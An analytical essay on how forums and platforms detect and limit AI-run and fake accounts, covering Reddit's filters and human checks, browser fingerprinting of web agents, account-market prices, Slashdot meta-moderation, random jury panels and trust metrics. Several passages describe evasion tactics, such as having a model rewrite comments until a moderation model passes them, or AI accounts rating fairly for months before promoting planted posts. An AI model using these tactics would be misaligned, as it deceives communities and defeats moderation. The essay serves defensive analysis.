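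A model can read a post in seconds, so Rules Hub could remove much of the imbalance between the time it takes to write posts and the time it takes to check them. Reddit expects it eventually to take over many of AutoModerator's enforcement jobs, but some moderators doubt that it can. ZURB's *Reddit mods automod is load bearing* quotes one who said that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. This is a single complaint about a tool still in testing, but it shows how much a community can rely on AutoModerator for tasks other than judging what a post means.

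*LLM-Mod* (2024), an older test, gives some idea of the errors to expect. It had a language model judge 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model correctly passed 92.3% of the acceptable posts but was poor at catching violations. If a community received 1,000 acceptable posts a day, that model would wrongly flag about 77. Moderators could check those posts in a queue, but automatic removal would silence the people who wrote them. Today's models are much stronger, though *The Gray Area* (2026) found that they still do worse on cases where moderators disagree with each other.

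In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann and Turk (2026) expect language models' current problems with cost, bias and weak performance outside English to shrink. They argue that a written rule in a prompt still won't completely control how a model behaves. Moderators settle what a rule means partly by applying it, as the r/changemyview team does when it decides whether a post is sufficiently someone's own. If a model makes most of those decisions, the community may end up with the model's interpretation of the rule without having discussed it.

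Rules Hub is also better suited to enforcing rules against insults or off-topic questions, where the evidence is in the text, than a rule against AI writing. For that rule, the model has to guess how the text was written, just as a moderator does, and anyone it wrongly flags still has to persuade somebody that they wrote their own post. Because the community's rules are public, an operator can also have a language model check each comment against them and rewrite it until it passes. The tool would then save moderators time on ordinary rule-breaking but leave them the AI-written comments that are hardest to recognise.

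## What do site-wide filters and proof-of-human checks catch?

Site-wide filters can catch accounts opened in bulk or run with unusual software, even when the comments read perfectly. They are much weaker against a few accounts that look like ordinary people's. A proof-of-human check can show that a person is present, but not who will write the next comment. Nobody outside the platforms knows how many automated participants get through. Outsiders can roughly estimate what each surviving account costs an operator, and the phone check many sites rely on often adds less than a dollar.

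### What the platform sees and readers don't

A moderator judges a comment mainly by its text and its author's history, but the platform also has data on the connection it came through. The log that lyra published is a rare public example of such data. It dates from 2021, so Reddit's current filter probably works differently. Besides the account's age, karma and reports, the entry has a long code labelled TLS and a field reading "hosted: false", which probably means the connection didn't come from a data centre.

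TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Before the encryption starts, a browser sends the site a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) explains that the contents and order of that list depend on the software, so a site can use it as a *fingerprint*. A site can also run a short script that reads the browser's screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. If a browser identifies itself as one program but has the fingerprint of another, the site can suspect the visitor before they post anything.

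A simplified calculation shows why good prose doesn't cancel such evidence. Suppose 1% of new accounts are fake. Data-centre connections are 20 times as common among fake accounts as among real ones, and sharing a fingerprint with ten other accounts opened that afternoon is 15 times as common. If the two signals are independent, an account with both has

$$\text{odds of being fake} = \frac{1}{99} \times 20 \times 15 \approx 3$$

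or a probability of about 75%. If fluent, relevant comments are equally common in both groups, the text multiplies the odds by one and changes nothing. Even if such comments were twice as common among real accounts, the probability would fall only to 60%.

Real signals overlap, so a filter can't simply multiply them as this example does. The example also leaves a 25% chance that the account belongs to a real person, perhaps a student in a computer room where every machine is the same. The 2021 log may include a mistake of this kind. In lyra's copy, apparently with the names changed, the author of one hidden comment accused a user of being the same person as somebody else, and in another, from the same account, insisted that they were not "that other guy". Neither comment advertises anything. The log doesn't show whether the author was a troublemaker with a second account or a newcomer in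 an argument.

### What Reddit's figures show

Reddit has since added language models to its filter to look for suspicious activity from the moment somebody creates an account. In July 2026 the company said it was blocking 23 million views of spam a day, catching roughly 25,000 posts and comments, and revoking close to two million votes (Engadget, *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*). It also removes about 100,000 accounts a day, which PPC Land (2026) describes as a long-standing volume with no sign of a recent increase.

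Open Magazine's *Algorithm against Algorithm* quotes Reddit's figure for posts as "~25K net new spammy posts and comments a day". "Net new" probably means posts that the older systems would have missed. If so, many of the blocked views belong to other posts, and dividing views by posts, which gives 920 blocked views per post, produces a number that is too high. Reddit didn't say how many votes its users cast in a day, so the share represented by the two million revoked votes is unknown.

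None of these counts measures what the filter misses. If Reddit removes 100,000 fake accounts a day, it could be catching 99% of 101,000 or 10% of a million. An increase in removals could mean either a better filter or more spam.

Users' exposure to spam is a better measure, since it should fall when a filter improves. Reddit said its users saw 20% less spam. Engadget reports that this compares January to March 2026 with the previous three months, while Social Media Today reports it as a change from the previous year. Either way, Reddit can only count views of posts that it eventually recognised as spam. Suppose views of recognised spam fell from 100 million to 80 million while views of unrecognised spam rose from 50 million to 70 million. Reddit could truthfully report a 20% fall even though total spam views stayed at 150 million.

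A platform could estimate how many accounts its filter misses by opening test accounts or by having staff investigate a random sample of the accounts it passed. The published figures don't include such a test. The University of Zurich experiment accidentally tested the filter, which banned 21 of 34 accounts, but it covered only one operator, who posted very little.

Volunteer moderators have lost some of their evidence because Reddit now lets users hide their posting history. PPC Land reported a January 2025 post in which a moderator warned that bot farms were using the feature to conceal coordinated activity. Reddit's automated systems can still read a hidden history, but a moderator who wants to know whether an account has promoted the same product in many communities may have to trust that those systems have checked.

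### Recognising a web agent

*Web agents* are programs that use a language model to read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a browser. Fayolle and colleagues tested six of them in early 2026, along with older kinds of bot. They set up nine test sites with different defences and asked each agent to visit them and submit a form. Two of the six got past every defence in at least one configuration.

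The researchers then trained a classifier on the fingerprints from 1,383 visits, leaving out the simplest bots, to identify which tool or whether a person was behind each visit. It was right 99% of the time when it used network, encryption and browser information together, compared with about 60% when it used only the internet address and its provider. The commercial and open-source defences had therefore let in agents that could be identified from information available during the same visits. Modes advertised as stealthy often made an agent easier to recognise.

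That 99% is probably too optimistic for a real forum. The human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, and the classifier was tested on the same versions of the same agents it had trained on. A new agent, or a person with an unusual phone, would be harder to classify. Agents running on a user's own computer were also harder to distinguish than agents in the cloud, because they shared the user's network and often the same browser.

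False alarms matter more at Reddit's size than in a laboratory. Reddit had 121.4 million daily active users at the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. A filter that wrongly flagged one real person in a thousand would flag about 121,000 people a day.

Many sites have relied on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) retested four widely used defences against seven commercial puzzle-solving services and eight web agents. The services solved the puzzles every time, generally for less than a cent each. Against a newer kind of check, which silently scores the visitor's browser and behaviour instead of showing a puzzle, the services succeeded only 23% of the time on average.

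Silent scoring is already the more common choice. The researchers found at least one of the four defences on 35,786 of 350,174 popular websites, and a single silent system made up about two thirds of the installations. But silent scoring has to look for signs of trust that ordinary people have, so an attacker can acquire them too, and a better puzzle wouldn't fix this. In the tests, an agent that had gained this trust could keep using it at no measurable extra cost.

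Even perfect recognition of web agents would miss AI-written text that people post by hand. The Zurich researchers posted their comments this way, so fingerprinting would have correctly identified a person using a browser but not who wrote the text.

### Reddit's check for suspected accounts

On March 25, 2026, Reddit announced that it might ask an account to confirm that a person was behind it, but only if the account's behaviour suggested automation. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, called the checks targeted and rare.

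PPC Land describes the methods Reddit was considering. A *passkey* is a login credential stored on a phone, computer or security key, and using one normally requires a physical action such as a touch. This suggests that a person is present, but one person could confirm any number of accounts. A biometric service such as World ID, which scans people's irises, can also show that each account belongs to a different person, without giving Reddit their name. Government identity documents are the last resort, for countries whose laws require them. Huffman called them "the least secure, least private, and least preferred" option.

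Reddit checks only the accounts its filter suspects, so the check misses every fake account that the filter misses. Suppose the filter suspects 60% of fake accounts and the check stops 90% of those. Together they stop 54%, and a perfect check would raise that only to 60%. Accounts like the 13 that survived in Zurich's experiment might never be checked. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) makes the same criticism and notes that Reddit earned $847 million in a quarter from advertisements shown beside what it calls human conversation.

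Several members told Reddit they would leave if it made identity checks mandatory, whatever the technical safeguards. Many people post about an illness or a divorce only because nobody can connect the account to them. Huffman acknowledged this in an interview, saying "we don't know your name" was part of Reddit's promise to users, according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*.

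Checking only suspected accounts spares most members but can be hard on people flagged by mistake. One person who responded to the announcement had lost her Instagram account after the platform wrongly flagged it as automated. She sent in videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to.

Reddit also plans to use members' reports as evidence, including informal comments that call somebody a bot. That could help, since regulars notice odd behaviour in their own community. But the people accused of being bots on r/AskHistorians are often real experts, and a group could report someone with an unpopular opinion just to trigger a check. Huffman's post didn't describe a safeguard against this.

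### One person, one account

*Proof of personhood* is the general name for evidence that an account belongs to a human being, and in stronger forms to only one. A typical proposal works in two steps. An issuer checks once that somebody is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, and that person's device then stores a secret credential. When the person joins a forum, the device uses the secret and the forum's name to calculate a code:

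$$\text{code} = f(\text{secret}, \text{forum})$$

It also sends a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to a valid credential, without revealing which one. A person always produces the same code on a given forum, so the forum can easily spot a second account. The person's code on another forum is different, and the two sites can't match the codes to learn that the accounts share an owner.

Banning a person's code would have a large effect on operators with many accounts. That person can't return without a new credential, so the operator has to find another person, whereas the owner of a banned ordinary account can open another in minutes.

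The privacy of a proof-of-human check depends on how it is built and run. According to Help Net Security, Huffman promised that no system Reddit uses will expose a user's identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to the company doing the checking. Users can't easily verify that. A leak of biometric data would also be worse than a leaked password, because users can't change features such as their irises.

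Any strict requirement will shut out some people, such as those who lack documents, live far from a scanning device, share a phone with their family or refuse to comply. A support forum for refugees might lose the members it was set up for. Letting people choose between several issuers would reduce this problem, but someone could then collect an identity from each one. Issuers could prevent this by comparing records, but that would weaken privacy.

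Identities are also for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts that lists some as having passed real-name verification. An advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts work or show how many exist, but it suggests that a market can form even around a government identity check. Someone who never uses forums might gladly rent out a credential for a few dollars. The scheme would still limit an operator to the number of people willing to rent theirs out, and each ban would reduce that number by one.

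Proof of personhood does not establish who writes an account's comments. A verified person can let an AI agent post from the account unattended. A site could require a passkey before every comment, but that would be tiresome for someone who posts 20 times a day, and it would not stop them from pasting in a chatbot's answers.

Reddit has decided not to ban such writing across the site. A ban might catch people whom many communities would want to keep. For example, Avasthi (2026) opens a blog post criticising a new limit on scientific papers by disclosing that she "ranted to Claude", Anthropic's chatbot, and had it organise her complaints into a draft. She then argued with it and revised whatever she disagreed with. A proof-of-human check would reasonably pass her account, since the opinions are hers, but it would also pass an account whose human owner had never read its posts.

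### Limits on each account

If a site can't tell who is writing, it can still limit how much each account posts. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers publish papers before journals review them, introduced such a limit on October 1, 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and that volunteer moderators restrained the few who went well beyond it. But monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

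arXiv now lets each submitter send in up to two papers a month and have up to three active at a time, and rejected papers count. It calls the rule a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and decides how much AI-assisted output is reasonable.

The cap may not reduce the total by much. About 20,200 people submitting two papers each could produce September's total without exceeding the limit. A cap cuts the output of someone who submits ten papers a month, but not that of thousands of people who used to submit one and now submit two. The limit also applies only to the submitter, so five colleagues who take turns can submit ten papers a month. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers.

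The cap could still help moderators by spreading out the work or discouraging careless submissions, though neither benefit would necessarily show in the total. Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have, when researchers using AI and laboratory automation can honestly produce results faster. Counting rejected papers toward the cap also makes a mistaken rejection worse for the author, who loses half of that month's allowance.

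A cap would be easier to enforce on forums than in science, but also easier to get around, because a forum member can start again under any name, while a scientist needs one that colleagues recognise. If a forum allows five comments a day per account, an operator with 100 accounts can post 500 a day. A cap therefore works only as well as the barriers to opening more accounts.

### What a hundred accounts cost

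In the Zurich experiment, 13 of 34 accounts survived, or 38%. An operator who wanted 100 surviving accounts at that rate would need about 260 attempts:

$$\text{attempts} = \frac{100}{13/34} \approx 262$$

The sample is only 34 accounts, so the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 55%, which would mean about 180 to 420 attempts. Survival would probably also fall as the operation grew, because a filter would have more patterns to find among 260 related accounts than among 34. If the filter connected the accounts, it could remove them all at once.

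Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and sellers offer to receive those codes for fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in the journal Science, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price over a year was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. For accounts on X, the worldwide average was $0.10.

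The table shows the cost of 100 surviving accounts at those prices. The bottom row is an invented price for renting a verified identity.

| Price of an attempt | 38% survive | 10% survive | 1% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $26 | $100 | $1,000 |
| $0.26 | $68 | $260 | $2,600 |
| $4.93 | $1,290 | $4,930 | $49,300 |
| $20 | $5,230 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

At American prices, a filter that removes 62% of accounts raises the cost of getting the same number past it from $26 to $68, which almost anyone could still afford. Paying the Japanese price instead of the American one multiplies the cost by 19. The cost of each surviving account is the price of an attempt divided by the share that survive, so making accounts ten times as expensive has the same effect as letting a tenth as many survive. When an attempt costs a few cents, even a filter that catches 99% of accounts raises the cost of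 each survivor to only a few dollars.

These prices cover only phone codes, not connections, language models or the operator's time, and Reddit's own costs may be quite different. The services also don't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

An operator may not need to own accounts, because upvotes are for sale. Novaknown found them advertised at two cents each and estimated that raising a planted post's score into the range of posts that chatbots quote costs about 40 cents. The advertised price doesn't show how many of those votes last. If the nearly two million votes that Reddit revokes each day had each cost two cents, buyers would be losing about $40,000 a day. That would be a real deterrent unless sellers replaced the revoked votes.

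The cost needed to deter an operator depends on what the operator wants. A spammer who earns $2 from each account will stop when each surviving account costs $3. A government trying to influence an election may regard $50,000 as cheap. The Cambridge researchers found that prices rose before national elections by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where phone numbers reveal an account's country. They found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. On those sites, an account registered in Russia, where a code cost $0.08, can post about American politics without most readers noticing where it was registered. High prices in one country therefore do little to protect a forum that accepts accounts from everywhere.

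Sites can make bot accounts more expensive themselves. The moderator who complained about hidden profiles wanted accounts to be a year old before they could hide their history, to "Increase the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms." A waiting period makes sellers hold accounts for longer before they are worth much, and doesn't affect established members. A $5 joining fee would work faster, adding about $1,300 to the cost of 100 surviving accounts in the Zurich example, but a teenager who wanted to post one question about a broken laptop would also have to pay it.

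## Does it help to have users judge the moderators?

Letting users judge the moderators, known as meta-moderation, helps a site find moderators who are regularly unfair. It works much less well against an account that moderates fairly until a decision matters to its operator, which an automated participant can easily do. The best evidence comes from Slashdot and is more than 20 years old. No published study seems to have tested meta-moderation against accounts run by language models.

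### How Slashdot chose its moderators

*Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999) describes how the site arrived at its system. At first the staff deleted bad comments themselves. When they couldn't keep up, Slashdot's founder, Rob Malda (CmdrTaco), appointed about 25 moderators. He later added 400 more, but soon had to remove several dozen of the new ones for abuse. He then decided to give nearly every regular reader a little power for a short time.

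To be eligible to moderate, users had to be logged in, read the site about as often as the average user, and have non-negative karma. The software skipped the newest few thousand accounts. Every 30 minutes, it counted the comments and gave a proportional number of tokens to randomly chosen eligible users. A user who collected enough tokens became a moderator, with five points to use within three days.

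Each point raised or lowered one comment's score by 1 on a scale from −1 to 5, and the moderator had to choose a label such as "Informative" or "Flamebait". A logged-in user's comment normally started at 1 and an anonymous one at 0. Readers could hide everything below a score of their choice. Nobody could post and moderate in the same discussion.

Karma mainly reflected how moderators had rated a user's comments. O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables* lists the default settings of Slashdot's software, in which karma ran from −25 to 50. Users with karma above 25 could post comments with a starting score of 2, while comments from users below −10 started at 0. Slashdot capped karma because a user with an enormous score would hardly notice being marked down.

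Users who thought a rating was unfair could write to Malda, who usually disagreed with them. Meta-moderation, added in September 1999, had other users judge the ratings instead. According to Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation*, anyone whose account was among the oldest 92.5% could take part. *Coase's Penguin, or Linux and the Nature of the Firm* reports that volunteers looked at ten randomly chosen ratings and marked each one fair, unfair or neither. Unfair marks lowered the moderator's karma, and a moderator whose karma fell far enough lost the right to moderate. The marks didn't change the comment's score.

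### What two months of ratings showed

Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed Slashdot's logs from the end of May to the end of July 2003. The logs cover 489,948 comments, 293,608 ratings by 24,069 moderators, and nearly 1.6 million marks by meta-moderators, or about five marks per rating.

On Slashdot, meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the ratings they checked, accepting 94% of upgrades but only 77% of downgrades. They gave mostly unfavourable marks to 453 moderators, about 2% of the total. The site therefore had few moderators who consistently defied the community, and meta-moderation could identify them.

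Agreement doesn't prove that the ratings were right, because meta-moderators saw the moderator's label before deciding, and accepting "Insightful" takes less thought than objecting to it. Experience also made little difference. In April 2003, Slashdot reported that meta-moderators judged 79% of ordinary users' downgrades fair, compared with 84% of those by its paid editors. Since they rejected about one in six of even the editors' downgrades, much of the disagreement was probably about taste.

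The ratings often came too late to guide readers. Half of a typical discussion's comments appeared within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to do so. Moderators found bad comments faster, and half of those they pushed down to 0 or −1 reached that score within 28 minutes.

Meta-moderation also did little for people whose comments moderators had treated unfairly. Other moderators reversed only 40% of the downgrades that at least two thirds of meta-moderators called unfair, and 34% of such upgrades. Unfairly downgraded comments that had fallen to −1 recovered least often, presumably because fewer moderators saw them. Formal meta-moderation is rare, and Wikipedia users undo unfair decisions directly, according to *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020).

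Moderators never rated 72% of comments. They rated 59% of comments in the first fifth of a discussion but only 7% of those in the last fifth, and 48% of comments that started a thread but 22% of replies. The pattern remained when Lampe and Resnick adjusted for comment length, anonymity and the author's karma, to check whether late comments and replies were simply worse. They also measured how long comments waited for a first rating, which should depend less on quality. The median wait was 288 minutes for late comments and 22 for early ones. The waits did not support their claim that comments with higher starting scores got attention sooner: the median was 37 minutes for comments starting at −1 and 108 for those starting at 2.

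Slashdot's old list of frequently asked questions included a complaint that early posts by confident-sounding authors collected points they didn't deserve. An automated participant can always post early. Malda advised moderators to check links and to skip comments they couldn't judge, and this advice matters more now that software can write such posts.

### Which rules would slow an automated account?

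*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) is the closest thing to a test with language models. It simulates a social network of AI agents with and without moderation to see how moderation changes what they post. It doesn't show what happens when some of the judges are fake, so for now the effect of Slashdot's rules has to be inferred from their design.

Random selection and scarce points would probably help most. An operator couldn't choose which accounts received points or save the points for an election. Slashdot's moderators made about 4,800 ratings a day in 2003. An operator who ran 1% of the moderating accounts, or about 240, could make around 48 of those ratings, enough to raise 16 ordinary comments from a score of 1 to 4. About 580 comments a day ended with a score of 4 or 5, so the operator would add about 3% to the site's most visible comments.

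The same 48 points could do far more damage in a single discussion. The median story had 257 comments, and at the usual rate about 19 of them would end with a score of 4 or 5. Sixteen planted comments with those scores would nearly double that number, unless other moderators marked them down.

Scarce points also make it harder for honest users to respond to a flood. A single user could post dozens of junk comments, and several moderators would have to spend their points to hide them. Slashdot relied on its editors, who had unlimited points, to clear these floods in seconds, but an editor couldn't clear 50 plausible comments as quickly.

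Excluding new accounts forces an operator to plan ahead, but Slashdot's rule for meta-moderators had a loophole because it excluded the newest 7.5% of accounts, however old they were. Suppose an operator opens 1,000 accounts on a site that already has 100,000. Those accounts can't meta-moderate yet, but if the operator then opens about 8,200 throwaway accounts, these become the newest 7.5% and make the first 1,000 eligible. A minimum age in days would close this loophole, though the operator could still wait for the accounts to reach it.

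Karma and meta-moderation both judge an account by its past behaviour, and a language model can easily post sensible comments and rate other people's comments fairly for months. Suppose an account uses four of every five moderation points honestly and the fifth to promote a planted comment. If the planted comment is well written and the account labels it "Informative", meta-moderators may well call the rating fair. Even if they always called it unfair, and accepted 94% of the honest ratings, about 75% of the account's marks would still be favourable. That is well above the share for the 453 moderators whom meta-moderators mostly disagreed with. Slashdot's *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc* says only that meta-moderation "ideally" takes access away from bad moderators.

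An operator could also use meta-moderation against honest moderators. If 10% of the marks came from accounts that called every rating unfair, a moderator who would otherwise have 92% favourable marks would have about 83%. That drop would remove few moderators, and because the software chose the ratings at random, the operator couldn't easily single out one opponent.

### Panels of five

A site could give users more power by letting a panel of them decide each disputed case, but the panel is only as trustworthy as the pool it comes from. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025), a proposal that relies on user juries, acknowledges that attackers who dominate the jury pool could undermine the whole scheme.

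Suppose a site draws five judges at random from a large pool and follows the majority. If one operator controls a share *a* of the pool, the probability that the operator holds at least three of the five seats is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, a^k (1-a)^{5-k}$$

An operator who controls 10% of the pool holds a majority on about 0.9% of panels. The share of panels rises to about 16% with 30% of the pool, and to half with 50%. Larger panels help honest users as long as honest users are the majority of the pool. With 15 judges, an operator with 30% of the pool holds a majority on only 5% of panels, but one with 60% holds a majority on 79%, compared with 68% of the smaller panels.

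The calculation assumes that every account is equally likely to be selected. If judges volunteer, as Slashdot's meta-moderators did, the most active ones have more influence. The median meta-moderator made 25 marks in two months but the mean was 84, so a few people did a large part of the work. Automated accounts can keep up a high rate of judging indefinitely. If an operator controls 5% of the accounts and each is ten times as active as a normal one, those accounts fill about a third of the seats. The operator would then control about 23% of five-judge panels, compared with 0.1% if the site drew accounts equally. A limit on how often each account can serve would remove this advantage.

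### Honest judges who disagree

The figures for panels so far assume that honest judges are always right and therefore always agree, but moderators' records suggest otherwise. *The Gray Area* covers five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits, ending when ChatGPT came out. The researchers called a case disputed if two or more moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same post or comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of 4.3 million actions. These communities had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so other subreddits may have fewer disputes.

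Most disputes were people correcting bots. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person last. For example, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter matched the letters "tren".

It is harder to tell how often people disagreed with each other. The researchers report that 54% of disputed actions were in cases with only human moderators, which would be about 7% of all actions. But they also report that only 7.8% of disputes both started and ended with a human, which would be closer to 1% of all actions. These figures are difficult to reconcile, because any case with only human moderators must start and end with one.

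Both could understate how much moderators differ, because the logs record a disagreement only if a second moderator reviewed the comment and acted on it. Slashdot's meta-moderators checked random ratings whether or not anyone had complained, and they rejected 23% of downgrades. On Reddit, disputes were more common where a writer's intent was unclear. Trolling made up nearly 10% of disputed cases and about 5% of undisputed ones, while moderators seldom disagreed about formatting.

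When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served an average of 51 days longer. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting beginners. It could also mean that senior moderators get to make the final decision.

An operator can exploit honest disagreement without controlling a majority. If each honest judge independently makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, and the operator's judges always do, the chance that a randomly drawn judge votes wrongly is

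$$q = a + (1-a)\,e$$

Putting *q* in place of *a* in the earlier formula gives the share of five-judge panels that reach the wrong decision:

| Honest judges who are wrong | No operator | Operator has 10% | Operator has 30% | Operator has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 16% | 50% |
| 23% | 8% | 17% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 76% | 90% |
| 70% | 84% | 87% | 93% | 97% |

The second row uses Slashdot's rate of disagreement on downgrades as a rough guide to error. In that row, an operator who controls 10% of the pool raises the share of wrong decisions from 8% to 17%, even though the operator's judges hold a majority in fewer than one panel in a hundred. Most of the added errors come from panels where the honest judges split and one or two fake votes decide the outcome.

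The table probably overstates the panels' accuracy, since it assumes that honest judges make mistakes independently. If they all made mistakes on the same cases, the panel would be wrong 23% of the time even without an operator. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a related problem with AI agents, whose reports add little information when they all repeat one source.

### When the judges can't tell

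Suppose the panel has to decide whether a machine wrote a comment. If honest judges can't tell machine text from human text, they are guessing, and a panel with no fake judges still clears half of all machine-written comments. If fluent writing persuades 70% of judges that a person wrote the comment, a panel of five clears it 84% of the time, and a panel of 15 clears it 95% of the time. Random selection makes it hard for an operator to place fake judges on a panel, but it gives no protection here because the honest judges are the ones making the errors.

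A site could choose judges for their skill instead. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who rarely or never used language models were poor at recognising machine-written text and too confident in their answers. The majority vote of five people who often used such models for writing was accurate.

Members might prefer expert judges. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), a survey about Facebook, participants largely regarded expert panels as trustworthy and impartial. Some distrusted juries of randomly chosen users, and one said that such a juror "could be just about anybody".

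Choosing by skill would make the pool much smaller, though, so an operator would need fewer accounts to control a given share of it. A skills test might not keep those accounts out, because some language models are also good at recognising machine-written text. An operator's account could pass the test, judge other people's comments accurately for months, and vote the wrong way only when the panel was judging one of the operator's own comments.

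## Can networks of trust keep automated accounts out?

Networks of trust can limit how many fake accounts an operator gets accepted, however many the operator creates, but they can't exclude an account that real members have chosen to trust. The mathematical guarantees depend on the number of *attack edges*, which are links of trust from an honest user to an account that an attacker controls. A language model that stays helpful over a long period can earn such links much more easily than a person can.

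### Vouching without a central authority

Douceur studied computers that interact only through messages, with no trusted agency to certify identities. Without that agency, a computer can test a new identity itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for the new one.

A direct test sets a task that one machine shouldn't be able to do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a few seconds. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten identities. The tests also have to happen at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can use one machine to pass them for any number of identities in turn.

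Fake accounts that have been accepted can vouch for more fakes, so Douceur concluded that vouching is safe without a central authority only under three conditions. All participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test all identities simultaneously, and more participants must vouch for each newcomer than there are faulty participants in the whole system. On a forum with 1,000 dishonest members, a newcomer would need more than 1,000 members to vouch for them. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

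The result does not rule out using an authority, even a small one. A forum's owner can name a few members as trustworthy, called *seeds*, and measure everyone else's standing from them.

### Why the starting point matters

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that if a reputation measure is *symmetric*, an account can in principle always raise its own reputation by creating fake accounts and linking them together. The computer scientist Traupman explains that a symmetric measure depends only on the pattern of links, so relabelling the accounts doesn't change their scores.

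*A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) describes an attack that shows why a trust metric needs a seed, which is an account trusted from the start. The attacker creates one fake account for every real member and copies all the links between the real members. If the most respected real member has a score of 900, that member's fake double also has 900, because the two networks have the same pattern of links. A seed in the real network distinguishes the two, since no link leads from it into the copy.

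Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which fake accounts can't raise scores that spread outward from a starting point, along paths or as a flow. In a simple case, trust flows through links that each have a fixed capacity. If only five units can reach the attacker's account, a thousand fakes behind it have to share those five.

A seed isn't enough by itself. Suppose a forum accepts everyone within three steps of its seed. If a member one step away vouches for a fake, that fake is two steps away and can bring in a million others at the third step.

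The theorem also assumes that honest members' links stay the same while the attacker adds fakes, so it doesn't cover an attacker who persuades more honest members to trust the account. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) propose stronger requirements for networks whose members do work for one another.

### Advogato's flow of trust

Advogato, a discussion site for free-software developers, began using a seed-based system in November 1999. Members certified one another, and only accepted members could post articles and comments. The site's creator, Raph Levien, had found that systems that judge each account separately are fragile (*Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, 2004). If an accepted account has only three certifications, an attacker who takes over those three certifiers can use them to certify any number of fakes, and each fake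 will look as good as the original account.

Advogato therefore judged the whole community at once:

1. The site measures how many certifications separate each account from the seed.
2. It gives each account a capacity that shrinks with distance. The seed had 800, accounts one or two steps away had 200, and accounts three steps away had 50.
3. Trust flows out from the seed along the certifications. Each account that it reaches keeps one unit and can pass on the rest, up to its capacity minus one.
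4. An algorithm finds the largest possible total flow, and the site accepts every account that keeps a unit.

If $C$ is the set of honest members who have certified a fake, and $c_x$ is the capacity of member $x$, then

$$\text{accepted fakes} \le \sum_{x \in C} (c_x - 1)$$

A deceived member three steps from the seed can let in at most 49 fake accounts, and one with a capacity of 200 can let in 199. Creating more fakes doesn't help the attacker, because they all have to share the trust that flows through the deceived members. Honest members also share a limited supply of trust, so a new certification can make someone else lose their place, although the total number accepted doesn't fall.

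Levien ran the calculation separately for three ranks (Apprentice, Journeyer and Master). After about 18 months, the site had more than 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or trolling. Levien called this evidence anecdotal. A small site for programmers also may not have attracted many determined attackers.

Ruderman found that an attacker can raise this limit by moving deceived members closer to the seed, because capacity depends on distance. In Ruderman's example, the attacker deceives one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 each, so the formula allows 399 fakes. The high-capacity member then certifies a fake, which certifies the 400 distant members. They are now two steps from the high-capacity member, so their capacities rise to 25 and the limit rises to 9,999. The actual number of fakes could be lower, because the extra trust would still have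 to reach those members from the seed. A commenter on Ruderman's blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, objected that the attack depends on how one interprets the original model.

Members' own certifications caused a simpler problem. Somebody impersonated Richard Stallman, the leader of the free-software movement, by registering under his initials, "rms". 288 members certified the fake account as a Master, the fourth-highest number of Master certifications. One of them was fairly sure that it wasn't Stallman but certified it anyway because Stallman "deserves props". The algorithm correctly followed the certifications and ranked the impostor as a Master.

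### EigenTrust's repeated averaging

Unlike Advogato, which either grants an account a rank or doesn't, EigenTrust gives every account a score. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks, where some participants sent out fake files. Each participant rates the others by subtracting bad downloads from good ones. The system sets negative totals to zero and scales each participant's ratings to add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by handing out huge scores.

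The system then updates everyone's trust repeatedly:

$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T} t^{(k)} + a\,p$$

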